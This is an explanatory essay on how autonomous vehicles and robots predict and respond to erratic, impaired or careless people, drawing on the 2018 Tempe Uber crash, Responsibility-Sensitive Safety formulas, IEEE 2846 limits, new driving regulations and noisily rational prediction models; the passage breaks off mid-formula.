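# How AI agents should respond to erratic or impaired people around them

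## The situations, the people and the four possible responses

Self-driving taxis, delivery robots and powered wheelchairs with their own sensors are agents because they sense their surroundings and choose their own actions. Some of the people around them will be drunk, confused, very young, ill or careless. How a machine should treat these people is partly an engineering question about what it can detect and how fast it can stop. It is also a question of ethics and law, because some of its possible responses amount to overruling a person.

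Three invented cases show the range of situations. At 2 a.m., a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger down a road when an oncoming car drifts over the centre line, corrects, and drifts again. In a care home, a robot is taking linen along a corridor when a resident with dementia walks out of a doorway into its path, stops, and turns back towards the robot. In a library, a man in a powered wheelchair that can brake and steer by itself pushes the joystick towards the top of a flight of stairs. He may not have seen the stairs, or he may be heading for the lift right beside them.

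### The loop, and where people upset it

All three machines repeatedly sense, predict, plan and act. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design for cars, in which each step has its own software. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Newer "end-to-end" systems learn these steps jointly, so the steps are less distinct. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, for instance, describes one component that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. The four steps still help locate a failure, since a system that learned them together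 can still miss a person, or detect her and misjudge where she is going.

Sensing fails when a person emerges from behind an obstacle. In January 2026, a child ran across a street in Santa Monica, California, from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo hit the child at low speed. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) reports that the collision happened within two blocks of a school at drop-off time. Nobody would call the child medically impaired, but children run into streets, and an SUV hides a small child from a camera regardless of the child's mental state.

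The same collision shows the limit of acting. According to the company's figures in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the car slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. An impact's energy grows with the square of the speed, so braking removed about seven-eighths of it, and the child had minor injuries. Braking did not prevent the collision because the child was too close for the car to stop in time.

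Erratic people disrupt the prediction step most directly. Waymo says that its software works out many possible paths for each road user, with different expectations for a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian. Such forecasts rely on people usually having a destination and taking a sensible route to it. When a resident turns round twice in a corridor, the destination is unclear, so the forecast either spreads across the whole corridor or, worse, stays narrow and wrong. (Wrong predictions about a pedestrian also contributed to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona.) A wide forecast makes planning harder because there may be no route that avoids every path the resident might take. A robot whose only rule is to stay clear will then not move.

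The agent's actions also change the person it is watching, which affects what it observes on the next pass of the loop. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), which synthesises earlier findings and reports no new experiment, gives the example of a car that asks its driver to look up from a film because of roadworks ahead. The driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready". The driver may have understood the situation, or may simply have done as the car asked. The same problem can arise in the corridor. If the linen robot beeps and the resident stops, the robot next observes a person standing still, which is also what it would observe if the resident had understood.

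### Erratic, impaired or malicious

Erratic behaviour departs from what the agent's model or the local rules lead it to expect. It is observable; for example, a camera can record a car crossing a line. But what counts as erratic also depends partly on the model. If developers trained the software on very few wheelchair users, it will classify ordinary wheelchair movement as erratic.

Impairment is a temporary or lasting condition, such as intoxication, dementia or a seizure, that reduces someone's ability to perceive, decide or act. An agent can only infer impairment, so it may miss a drunk driver who stays in lane on an empty road, or wrongly judge a sober driver to be impaired for swerving around a pothole.

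A swerve alone reveals little about its cause, which could be drink or a wasp. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013), from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a driver who swerves and hits a pedestrian after a swarm of bees enters the car. The driver is acquitted because they had lost all control through no fault of their own. Low blood sugar can also cause swerving, and it can look much like drunkenness. In the simulator studies that *Hypoglycemia and safe driving* reviews, people with type 1 diabetes crossed the midline, sped or braked inappropriately even when their blood sugar was only mildly low. The level at which their driving got worse, and how it got worse, differed from person to person. *Driving and diabetes* also reports missed traffic lights and road signs at moderately low levels. Simulators cannot show how often this happens on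 real roads, but they do show that the signs of low blood sugar overlap with those of drink.

People on the spot also misjudge the cause of erratic behaviour. *Elderly man who had hypo while driving guided to safety* describes how Toby French, a motorist in Somerset, called the emergency number about a man who was driving up kerbs and stopping at random. French thought the man was drunk, but began to suspect a medical problem when he noticed an older passenger and a mobility scooter in the car. The driver had diabetes and low blood sugar. Closer inspection does not always establish the cause. In an Ohio drink-driving case on FindLaw, a medical witness testified that low blood sugar could account for all the symptoms in question except the bloodshot eyes. The court also pointed out that in some diabetics a small amount of alcohol sets off the symptoms of intoxication, so both causes can be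 present at once.

Courts have to investigate causes because they have to settle blame, and even they struggle. Under the English rules that the Law Commission criticises, a diabetic who fails to take insulin, through no fault of their own, and then commits an allegedly criminal act counts as legally insane. One who took insulin as prescribed and lost all control goes free, even though the two might have driven identically. A robotaxi has only a few seconds, but it also has far less to decide. It needs to predict where the other car might go, and the cause of the erratic driving hardly matters in those seconds.

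The cause starts to matter after the swerve. A swerve round a pothole is over at once, but a drunk driver is likely to swerve again soon. A driver with low blood sugar may get worse, and needs sugar or an ambulance more than a police officer. French's phone call was a good response partly because it was right whether the driver was drunk or had low blood sugar.

In deliberate misconduct, the person perceives and decides well enough but chooses to endanger or obstruct others. "Malicious" is too strong a word for much of it, since street racers generally want a thrill and don't mean to hurt anyone. In May 2026 a car crashed into a freeway wall in Los Angeles and came to rest in front of a Waymo, which steered round it. Waymo's co-chief executive blamed street racing, according to 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026). The Waymo would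 have had to make the same manoeuvre if the other driver had fainted. Intent matters over repeated encounters, because someone who has worked out that robotaxis always give way can exploit it, which a confused resident is not going to do.

Even official records mix these categories. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Vehicle involvements by driver contributory factor and severity 2025* has rows for conditions, such as drink driving (30 vehicles) and sudden illness or mental defect (12), and for movements, such as sudden swerving or stopping (102). It also has a row for furious or dangerous driving (55). Most of the human error that an agent meets will be more ordinary, like inattentive driving, which involved 6,590 vehicles, far more than in any of those rows. Only 31 of the 6,590 were in fatal collisions, compared with 19 of the 55 driven furiously or dangerously.

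### Whose risk it is

The man in the wheelchair is its user, someone the agent serves. He can set preferences in advance, and the wheelchair can ask him what he wants. The driver of the weaving car is a bystander, who shares the road with the agent but has not agreed to anything and cannot be asked. The care-home resident is a bystander to the linen robot, but she would be a user of a robot that the home bought to keep her company.

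Feng makes similar distinctions for cars. A robotaxi passenger supplies goals and preferences, a driver in a partly automated car may also have to take over the driving, and people outside often have no established relationship with the vehicle. Feng also gives a warning that applies to every kind of user: a stored preference is evidence of what somebody wants, not of what they can do right now. A wheelchair may have years of data on how fast its user likes to go but none on whether he is fully awake today.

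The cases also differ in who could be hurt. The weaving driver endangers the robotaxi's passenger and everyone else on the road, and preventing harm to others is about the least controversial reason for interfering with someone. The wheelchair user mainly endangers himself, so stopping him for his own good is paternalism and needs a better justification. In the corridor, the robot is the hazard, so it can stop without overruling anyone or first working out whether the resident has dementia.

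Drunk-driving crashes mix these kinds of harm. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, reports in *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) that 11,904 people died in the United States in 2024 in crashes involving at least one driver with .08 grams of alcohol or more per decilitre of blood, the usual legal limit. That was 30% of all road deaths. Of those killed, 61% were the impaired drivers themselves, 12% were their passengers and 27% were people outside their vehicles. The passengers are hard to classify because some knowingly got in with a drunk driver, but 117 were children of 14 or younger.

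The 30% measures involvement, regardless of who was at fault. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, gives an estimate closer to causation. It estimates that keeping every driver at or above the .08 level off the road would prevent 25% of crash deaths. Britain's share is lower. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026) reports that about 220 people, 14% of those who died on the roads in 2024, died in collisions involving a driver over the limit, though this figure doesn't show cause either. British police recorded drugs almost as often as alcohol in 2025, marking 12% of fatal collisions as affected by drugs and 13% as affected by alcohol, according to road.cc.

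For a robotaxi, the pedestrian figures may matter more. In 27% of fatal US pedestrian crashes in 2024, the pedestrian had a blood alcohol level of .08 or higher, and in 15% a driver did. In 21%, the pedestrian was at or above that level and no driver had any alcohol in their blood, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). Robotaxis will therefore still encounter drunk pedestrians even if software replaces every drunk driver. These counts exclude people in wheelchairs, whom NHTSA does not class as pedestrians, and cover only alcohol, so they don't show how often dementia or low blood sugar plays a part.

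Fatal crash statistics are easy to misuse as estimates of how many drivers are impaired. Among drivers in fatal US crashes, 31% were alcohol-impaired at night and 10% by day. A robotaxi should instead start from the base rate, which is how common impairment is among everyone on the road at that hour, before considering any evidence about a particular car. At night, that rate is surely much lower than 31%, because nearly all sober drivers get home without being in a fatal crash.

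### Four responses and what they cost

An agent that meets one of these people can respond in four ways, any of which can be the wrong choice. It can avoid the person. It can warn them or somebody else, such as a nurse or the police. It can protect, which means acting to prevent the harm, by taking control if necessary. Or it can defer and let the person decide.

| Response | Cost when it is wrong | Who bears it |
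|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Delay, a blocked road or corridor, a collision from behind; the danger moves on to someone else | The agent's user, people nearby, whoever meets the erratic person next |
| Warn | Startles or shames the person; sends police to someone who is ill; teaches people to ignore alarms | Mostly the person who gets the warning |
| Protect | Overrules someone who was entitled to decide; the intervention itself may injure | That person, and sometimes others |
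| Defer | An injury that the agent could have prevented | The person, and anyone in the way |

Avoiding is often the best option, but a vehicle that stands still can block other people. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, reports that a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes during a fatal gas explosion, and that a remote dispatcher added to the delay by asking for an officer's identification.

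The responses can also be combined. French first warned, by phoning, and then protected: he waited for a safe moment, pulled round the other car and made it stop. He told the BBC he knew this was risky. A robotaxi could make the same kind of phone call fairly easily. Forcing another car to stop while carrying a passenger would be a much bigger step, because the passenger would share the risk without having chosen it.

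The wheelchair is the hardest of the three cases because needless stops add up. On any single approach to the stairs, braking is the easy choice. The man loses a few seconds and some dignity if he was only heading for the lift, but he may die if he has not seen the stairs and the wheelchair defers to him. If he takes the lift ten times a week, however, he passes the stairs 520 times a year. A wheelchair that misreads one approach in twenty will stop him needlessly 26 times a year, in front of other people, and he will switch the feature off once he learns how.

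## Deciding in advance which human errors to plan for

Before a robotaxi meets a weaving car, its developers have already decided how much bad behavior it should plan for. That decision is often an ordinary software setting, such as a top speed for pedestrians or a list of places where people cross. The engineer who chose the setting may not have thought about drunk or confused people, but it still determines what the robotaxi can be ready for.

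The developers have roughly three options for the oncoming car at 2 a.m. They can assume lawful conduct, so that the taxi keeps its speed until the other driver crosses the line. They can assume bounded misconduct, in which the driver may drift, brake late or jump a red light, but only so fast and so far. Or they can assume the physical worst case, in which the driver may at any moment do whatever the car's engine and tyres allow. The lawful assumption gives the smoothest ride but fails the first time somebody breaks a rule. A taxi built on the worst case could hardly go anywhere, although that assumption sounds safest.

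### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

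The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and doing 44 mph, which left plenty of time to stop. The software predicted an object's path partly from its type. It predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane, and it assigned a pedestrian no goal unless there was a crosswalk nearby. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, switched several times between that and unknown object, then changed the label to bicycle, back to unknown object and to bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane as travelling along that lane. So for more than four seconds it tracked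 a woman walking steadily towards the car's path without predicting that she would reach it.

The software detected that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the system delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to act. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and linked several of the contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture.

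The woman's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB said strongly indicated impairment, and the investigators thought the drug might explain why she walked out in front of an approaching car. It explains much less about why the software failed, because sober people cross there too. Uber's operators told the investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that did the same. The test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber had therefore planned for jaywalkers in training its staff but left them out of the list of goals its software could assign.

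Uber's repairs were fairly simple, and none depended on knowing that the woman had taken drugs. The revised software could assume that a pedestrian was trying to cross, wherever they were. It also kept an object's history when its label changed, and no longer waited before braking. In Uber's simulation of the same night, it recognised the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber already knew the details of the crash, this is weak evidence about the next crash, but decent evidence that this one was avoidable. Volvo's own simulation also suggests that it was avoidable. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, did not depend on knowing about the drugs either. Assuming ideal sensors, it would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the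 other three.

### What each worse assumption costs

If assuming lawful conduct is too optimistic, an agent can plan for worse conduct instead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, examines the drawbacks of doing so. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for how much room a car must leave.

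"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), does not require absolute safety. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it, and a rule against ever being boxed in "amounts to staying in the parking lot". An RSS car is instead designed for a *reasonable* worst case, with numerical limits on what another driver might do.

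The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The required gap, d, is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the agent's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The most the agent might accelerate before it responds is a. The agent can count on braking at b or harder, and it assumes the car ahead brakes no harder than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.

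Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph, the speed limit where the Tempe crash happened). The agent takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead may brake at 8 m/s².

- Before it responds, the agent covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- Braking from 21 m/s takes it another 441 ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres.
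- The car ahead stops in 400 ÷ 16 = 25 metres, which the agent can subtract.

The gap must therefore be 40.4 metres. If the car ahead may brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the required gap grows to 45.4 metres. If it may stop instantly, there is no stopping distance to subtract, and the agent needs the full 65.4 metres. The last column below assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required gap.

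| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Gap needed | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 | about 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 | about 1,430 |
| Stops dead | 65.4 m | 3.3 | about 1,020 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject planning for a car that stops dead because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". But a car does stop almost dead when it hits a bridge pier, and a drunk driver is more likely than most to hit one. An ordinary car can brake at only about 10 m/s² on a dry road, so the middle row covers nearly all the braking most drivers can do, and the bottom row covers crashes. Moving from the top row to the bottom reduces the road's capacity by more than a third.

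A developer can recover some of that space by letting the agent brake harder. An agent that could count on braking at 8 m/s² would need only 37.8 metres behind a car that might stop dead, less than in the top row. But it can't count on 8 m/s² in the rain, and the vehicle behind has to stop as well. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

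So far, planning for the worst case takes a few dozen metres, which would slow a robotaxi but not stop it. Planning for any possible sideways movement would make driving impractical. For two cars heading towards each other, RSS adds the two stopping distances together, which gives 131 metres if each is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². RSS requires this gap only if the cars are also too close sideways, which it calculates from a limit on how sharply each may swerve. Without that limit, every oncoming car on a two-lane road could be about to cause a head-on collision, so the taxi could never pass one. Parking would not make the taxi safe either. The 131 metres are enough only if the other driver also brakes, which an unconscious driver will not do.

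Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds as RSS requires, none will collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the car-following part with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. These proofs apply only when people stay within the model's limits, so they don't cover a case where the car ahead brakes harder than B. But drivers who break the limits are the ones this kind of planning most needs to cover.

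RSS has a second layer that requires the agent to avoid a crash when another road user fails to respond properly, if it can do so without causing another crash. The agent plans its escape assuming that the other car will keep accelerating or braking at its current rate, then hold a constant speed. That assumption is reasonable for a driver who has fallen asleep but poor for one who repeatedly drifts and corrects.

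This second layer also matters for blame. RSS aims for the agent never to *cause* an accident, which is a weaker goal than never hitting people. Arizona law required the woman in Tempe to give way to cars, so the Volvo might not have been at fault under a model that considered only right of way. But Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any road, and RSS accommodates that through the duty to escape.

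### Choosing the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers. Engineers have since agreed on which numbers are needed. In April 2022, IEEE, an international engineering association, issued IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that specifies which aspects of other people's movement a developer must set a limit for in a list of common driving scenarios.

IEEE (2022), an overview of the standard's final draft, gives examples of the limits a developer must assume for other road users' behaviour. When the automated vehicle is following another vehicle, the developer must assume a limit on how hard the one ahead may brake. When it is alongside another vehicle, the limits cover that vehicle's sideways speed and acceleration and its driver's reaction time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they cover speed, reaction time and how quickly the person may change direction. The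 scenarios include pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore one, so developers cannot assume that people will obey the law. The limits need not cover the physical worst case, only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The developer has to supply the values, and the results depend heavily on them. The overview lists pedestrian speeds from published research: an average of 1.5 m/s for walking, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at an intersection, and, from one group of sources, a running maximum of 12.4 m/s, about Usain Bolt's top speed. In one example, a person is on the pavement one metre from the car's path, and the car must have stopped by the time that person could be in front of it. The car again takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s².

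If the person might turn and walk into the road at 1.5 m/s, they arrive in 0.67 seconds. That leaves 0.17 seconds for braking, so the car can go no faster than 0.7 m/s, which is slower than the person walks. If the person might run at 4.6 m/s, they arrive before the car has begun to respond, and the only permissible speed is zero. Even assuming only that anyone on a pavement might walk into the road would bring a robotaxi nearly to a halt.

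Slow machines mostly avoid this problem, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A linen robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with the same half-second response and gentle braking of 1 m/s², stops within 40 centimetres. Its developers can assume that a resident may turn into its path anywhere in the corridor, and the robot will still be able to deliver the linen.

Cars need a way to assume less sideways movement from people who are merely walking along, and setting a separate limit for each scenario provides one. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. They sorted encounters into scenarios and used the most extreme value in each as the limit. In 4,416 encounters where a pedestrian was beside a car and their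 paths were not expected to cross, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s. With that limit, the person one metre away needs four and a half seconds to reach the car's path, and the car may travel at 16 m/s, or 36 mph.

The gain is large, and it comes almost entirely from how people were sorted into scenarios. Those who stepped into the road went into a different scenario, so the 0.22 m/s describes only people who stayed out of it. A drunk man on the pavement is grouped with them until he steps off the kerb, and by then the car has been driving at a speed suited to people who stay off the road. The recordings also come from weekdays on a campus, when drunk pedestrians are probably rare. For cyclists riding beside a car, the maximum sideways speed across 73 encounters was zero, but no developer should let a car assume that cyclists never wobble. An observed maximum is also an awkward limit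 because more recording can raise it but never lower it, so with enough recording an exceptionally fast person would eventually set it.

A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, addresses part of this difficulty. IEEE (2025) describes it as guidance on finding values for the limits, checking them against the agent's resulting behaviour, and updating them as a scenario develops. Updating is the useful part when people are erratic. If a driver has crossed the centre line twice, the usual limit on drifting doesn't hold for that car, and the agent can widen it there while keeping the usual limit for other oncoming drivers.

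None of these documents covers the agent's own mistakes about the person. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety puts errors of perception and prediction outside the scope of both the 2022 standard and its first amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which IEEE has approved and the group lists as awaiting publication. Even if Uber's developers had set generous limits for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, their car could still have hit the woman in Tempe, because the software would have applied the limits for a vehicle or a bicycle.

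### The driver a machine has to match

Regulators have mostly declined to set limits of this kind. According to IEEE's overview, only two rules contained such limits in early 2022. A German rule allowed an automated car to assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², as in the middle row of the table. A UN rule on lane-keeping systems classed any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

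The newer UN regulation on automated driving instead sets a general level of safety, which must at least equal that of a "competent and careful human driver". The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists what manufacturers need to show that they meet this level: an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, credible tests (including simulated ones), continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road, and a device in each vehicle that records safety data. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the regulation relies on these requirements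 more than on tests with a pass mark.

The regulation is probably not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month of adoption, while the British government expects early 2027. The later date looks right because the United Nations (2026) only sent out its formal notice on 30 July, and states can still opt out under that notice.

A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats "careful" as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may compare the vehicle with a defined human standard, called a reference driver, with a list of good driving behaviours, or with both. Waymo's reference driver is simulated and always attentive. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

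There is a good case for this flexibility, because sensible limits differ between a motorway and a school street, and a number in an international treaty is hard to change. The drawback is that it is now mainly each manufacturer that decides, in its safety file, how to balance traffic flow against the safety of someone who steps off a kerb. The 2017 paper proposed that regulators settle this in public.

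*Automated vehicles* (2026), which sets out the British government's draft safety principles, adopts the same standard and is clearer about which drivers count. It explains that the population of average drivers includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. The tenth principle requires any comparison with human drivers to use data sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The government published the draft in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September.

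The exclusion makes a large difference. If drink-driving causes a quarter of American crash deaths, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates, a machine could be about a quarter safer than the average American driver and still be no safer than the average sober one. Distracted drivers lower the average further.

When an earlier British government proposed the careful-and-competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard and others because they doubted that machines could meet it. In the 2025 call for evidence, one respondent warned that a stricter standard might provoke aggressive driving from people stuck behind over-cautious vehicles. The government also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out, partly because British trials are too small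 to show whether a vehicle meets one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the problem with fatal crashes, which human drivers have about once in a million hours. A car with the same rate has roughly a 37% chance of completing a million test hours without a fatal crash, which would make it look perfect. Encounters with badly impaired people make up only a fraction of those hours, so test mileage is even weaker evidence of how a car handles them.

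The standard for judging an automated vehicle leaves out drunk drivers, but the vehicle still has to cope with them on the road. The third British principle requires vehicles to predict hazards and respond to them proactively, and a competent human driver knows that some people out at 2 a.m. have been drinking.

The standard gives a clear answer in Tempe without requiring an agreed limit on how pedestrians may behave. The NTSB calculated that 3.9 seconds before impact, the woman had just entered the next lane, in plain view of an attentive driver. Such a driver could have stopped in time by braking within the next 1.9 seconds. Uber's system had detected her even earlier but did worse. The weaving car is harder to judge because some careful, competent drivers would pull over at the first drift, while others would slow down, keep to the edge of the lane and wait to see what the other driver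 did.

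## Predicting a person whose movements do not fit the model

Worst-case bounds apply equally to everyone. Within them, an agent still has to estimate where a particular person will be over the next few seconds, even if that person, like the care-home resident, stops and turns back without warning. The linen robot could try to predict her movements better, or it could detect that its predictions about her keep failing and leave her more room. The second option is easier and works even when nobody can tell why she turned back.

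### The noisily rational model

A common way to predict people who have goals is the noisily rational model, which fits in one line:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(a′)) over every action a′ open to the person

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. Q(a) is the action's value, or how well it serves the goal the agent assumes the person has. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how strongly these values affect the person's choice. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to take any action, and at a very high β they almost always take the action with the highest value.

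Suppose the resident is heading for the dining room. At each junction she can take the shortest way, a ten-metre detour or a twenty-metre detour. Counting −1 for every ten extra metres, the three values are 0, −1 and −2. If β is 3, every extra ten metres makes a route about 20 times less likely, so the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. If β is 0.1, they are 37%, 33% and 30%, which is little better than a guess. (The size of β depends on the units. If the developers counted single metres, the same behaviour would have a β of 0.3 instead of 3.)

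The robot doesn't know which β fits her, so it starts 90% sure of 3 and gives the other 10% to 0.1. Then she takes the ten-metre detour. The robot multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that detour under each β:

- For β = 3, 0.9 × 0.0473 = 0.0426.
- For β = 0.1, 0.1 × 0.332 = 0.0332.

The first number is 56% of the total, so the robot's belief in β = 3 falls from 90% to 56%. If she takes the ten-metre detour at the next junction too, the same calculation lowers it to 15%. To forecast her choice at the following junction, the robot averages the two sets of probabilities, weighted by these beliefs.

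| What the robot has observed | Belief in β = 3 | Shortest way | Ten-metre detour | Twenty-metre detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| One ten-metre detour | 56% | 69% | 17% | 13% |
| Two ten-metre detours | 15% | 46% | 29% | 25% |

After two detours, the robot has to assume she may well be on any of the three routes. The forecast widens faster the further ahead it reaches. The chance that she takes the shortest way at three junctions in a row falls from 78% at the start to 17% after the two detours.

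The robot regains confidence in its predictions more slowly than it loses it. A ten-metre detour is seven times as likely under β = 0.1 as under β = 3, but the shortest route is only 2.6 times as likely under β = 3 as under β = 0.1. She would have to take the shortest route four times in a row to bring the robot's confidence back to about where it started.

### A drone, a coffee spill and 48 walks

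*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. Researchers had traditionally called β the rationality coefficient and taken a low β to mean that the person was irrational. The paper instead treats β as model confidence, a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's movements. If the drone's map omits a coffee spill, someone who walks round the spill appears irrational because of the error in the map.

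The arithmetic is the same under either reading, but the reading affects what a designer may conclude. A low β justifies giving a person more room, but not recording her as confused or drunk.

At every time step, the drone's software does four things:

1. It works out from her latest position which way the person moved.
2. It updates its belief over about ten values of β, then evens that belief out slightly so that old observations count for less.
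3. It applies the formula repeatedly to get a map of where she may be at each future moment.
4. It rejects any point on a planned path where the chance of a collision is above 1%, after adding a margin for the drone's own deviation from its plan.

Fisac and colleagues leave the choice of the 1% limit to whoever designs or operates the system. A stricter limit can leave the drone with nowhere to go. In the care home, suppose the linen robot plans to use the twenty-metre route itself. At the start, the chance of meeting the resident there is 3%, so a 1% limit rules the route out. Once she has taken the shortest way at two junctions, the chance drops to 0.7% and the robot may use the route.

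The limit is looser than it sounds, because the software checks each moment separately and takes the worst one as the risk of the whole path. If a path has ten moments at 1% each, the overall risk could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk, and rely on the drone to replan as the risk rises.

A limit on probability has another weakness, which matters more for erratic people: a very vague forecast spreads the probability over so many places that no single spot looks dangerous. The drone's room was 3.66 metres square, and its software counted a collision if the drone came inside a 30-centimetre square around the person. If she were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of a collision at any given spot would be about 0.7%, and the limit would let the drone fly anywhere. The margin for the drone's own deviation raises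 that figure, but a bigger room lowers it. A designer who relies on a widening forecast therefore also needs a minimum distance.

For the main test, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, 16 walks in each of three set-ups, and simulated a drone flying among the recorded walkers. They compared inferred β with a fixed β of 0.05, at which the drone hardly relies on its model, and a fixed β of 10, at which it relies on the model however the person moves.

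When people walked straight to a goal that the drone had in its model, all three versions kept about the same distance and took about the same time, although Fisac and colleagues had expected the distrustful version to be slower. When people had to step round a spill that was missing from the drone's map, the version with inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the walker. In the last set-up, people walked to two goals that were in the drone's model and then to a third that was not. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one with inferred β was several seconds faster.

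Adapting β never made things worse, and it clearly improved safety in one of the three set-ups. The two fixed values it was compared with were fairly easy to beat because they sit at opposite ends of the scale, and a sensible value in between might have done nearly as well. The walkers also had good reasons for every deviation, so the test didn't cover people who sway or double back for no reason. Such movements would lower β just as quickly.

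### People who err in a pattern

Lowering β spreads probability more evenly across a person's options, but at any β the formula gives the best action at least as much probability as any other. If someone reliably chooses the second-best action, the model can get no closer than treating all their options as equally likely.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Biyik and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. In some questions the light turned red 95% of the time, and in others 5%. At 5%, accelerating was the better choice on average, yet most people still chose to stop, whether or not they had a time limit. When one option was far better, people chose it 93% of the time, so they evidently understood the task.

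To predict such choices, Kwon and colleagues kept the exponential formula but changed the values that go into it, using a theory from behavioural economics called cumulative prospect theory. The theory lets losses weigh more than equal gains, and it replaces each probability p with a distorted one:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

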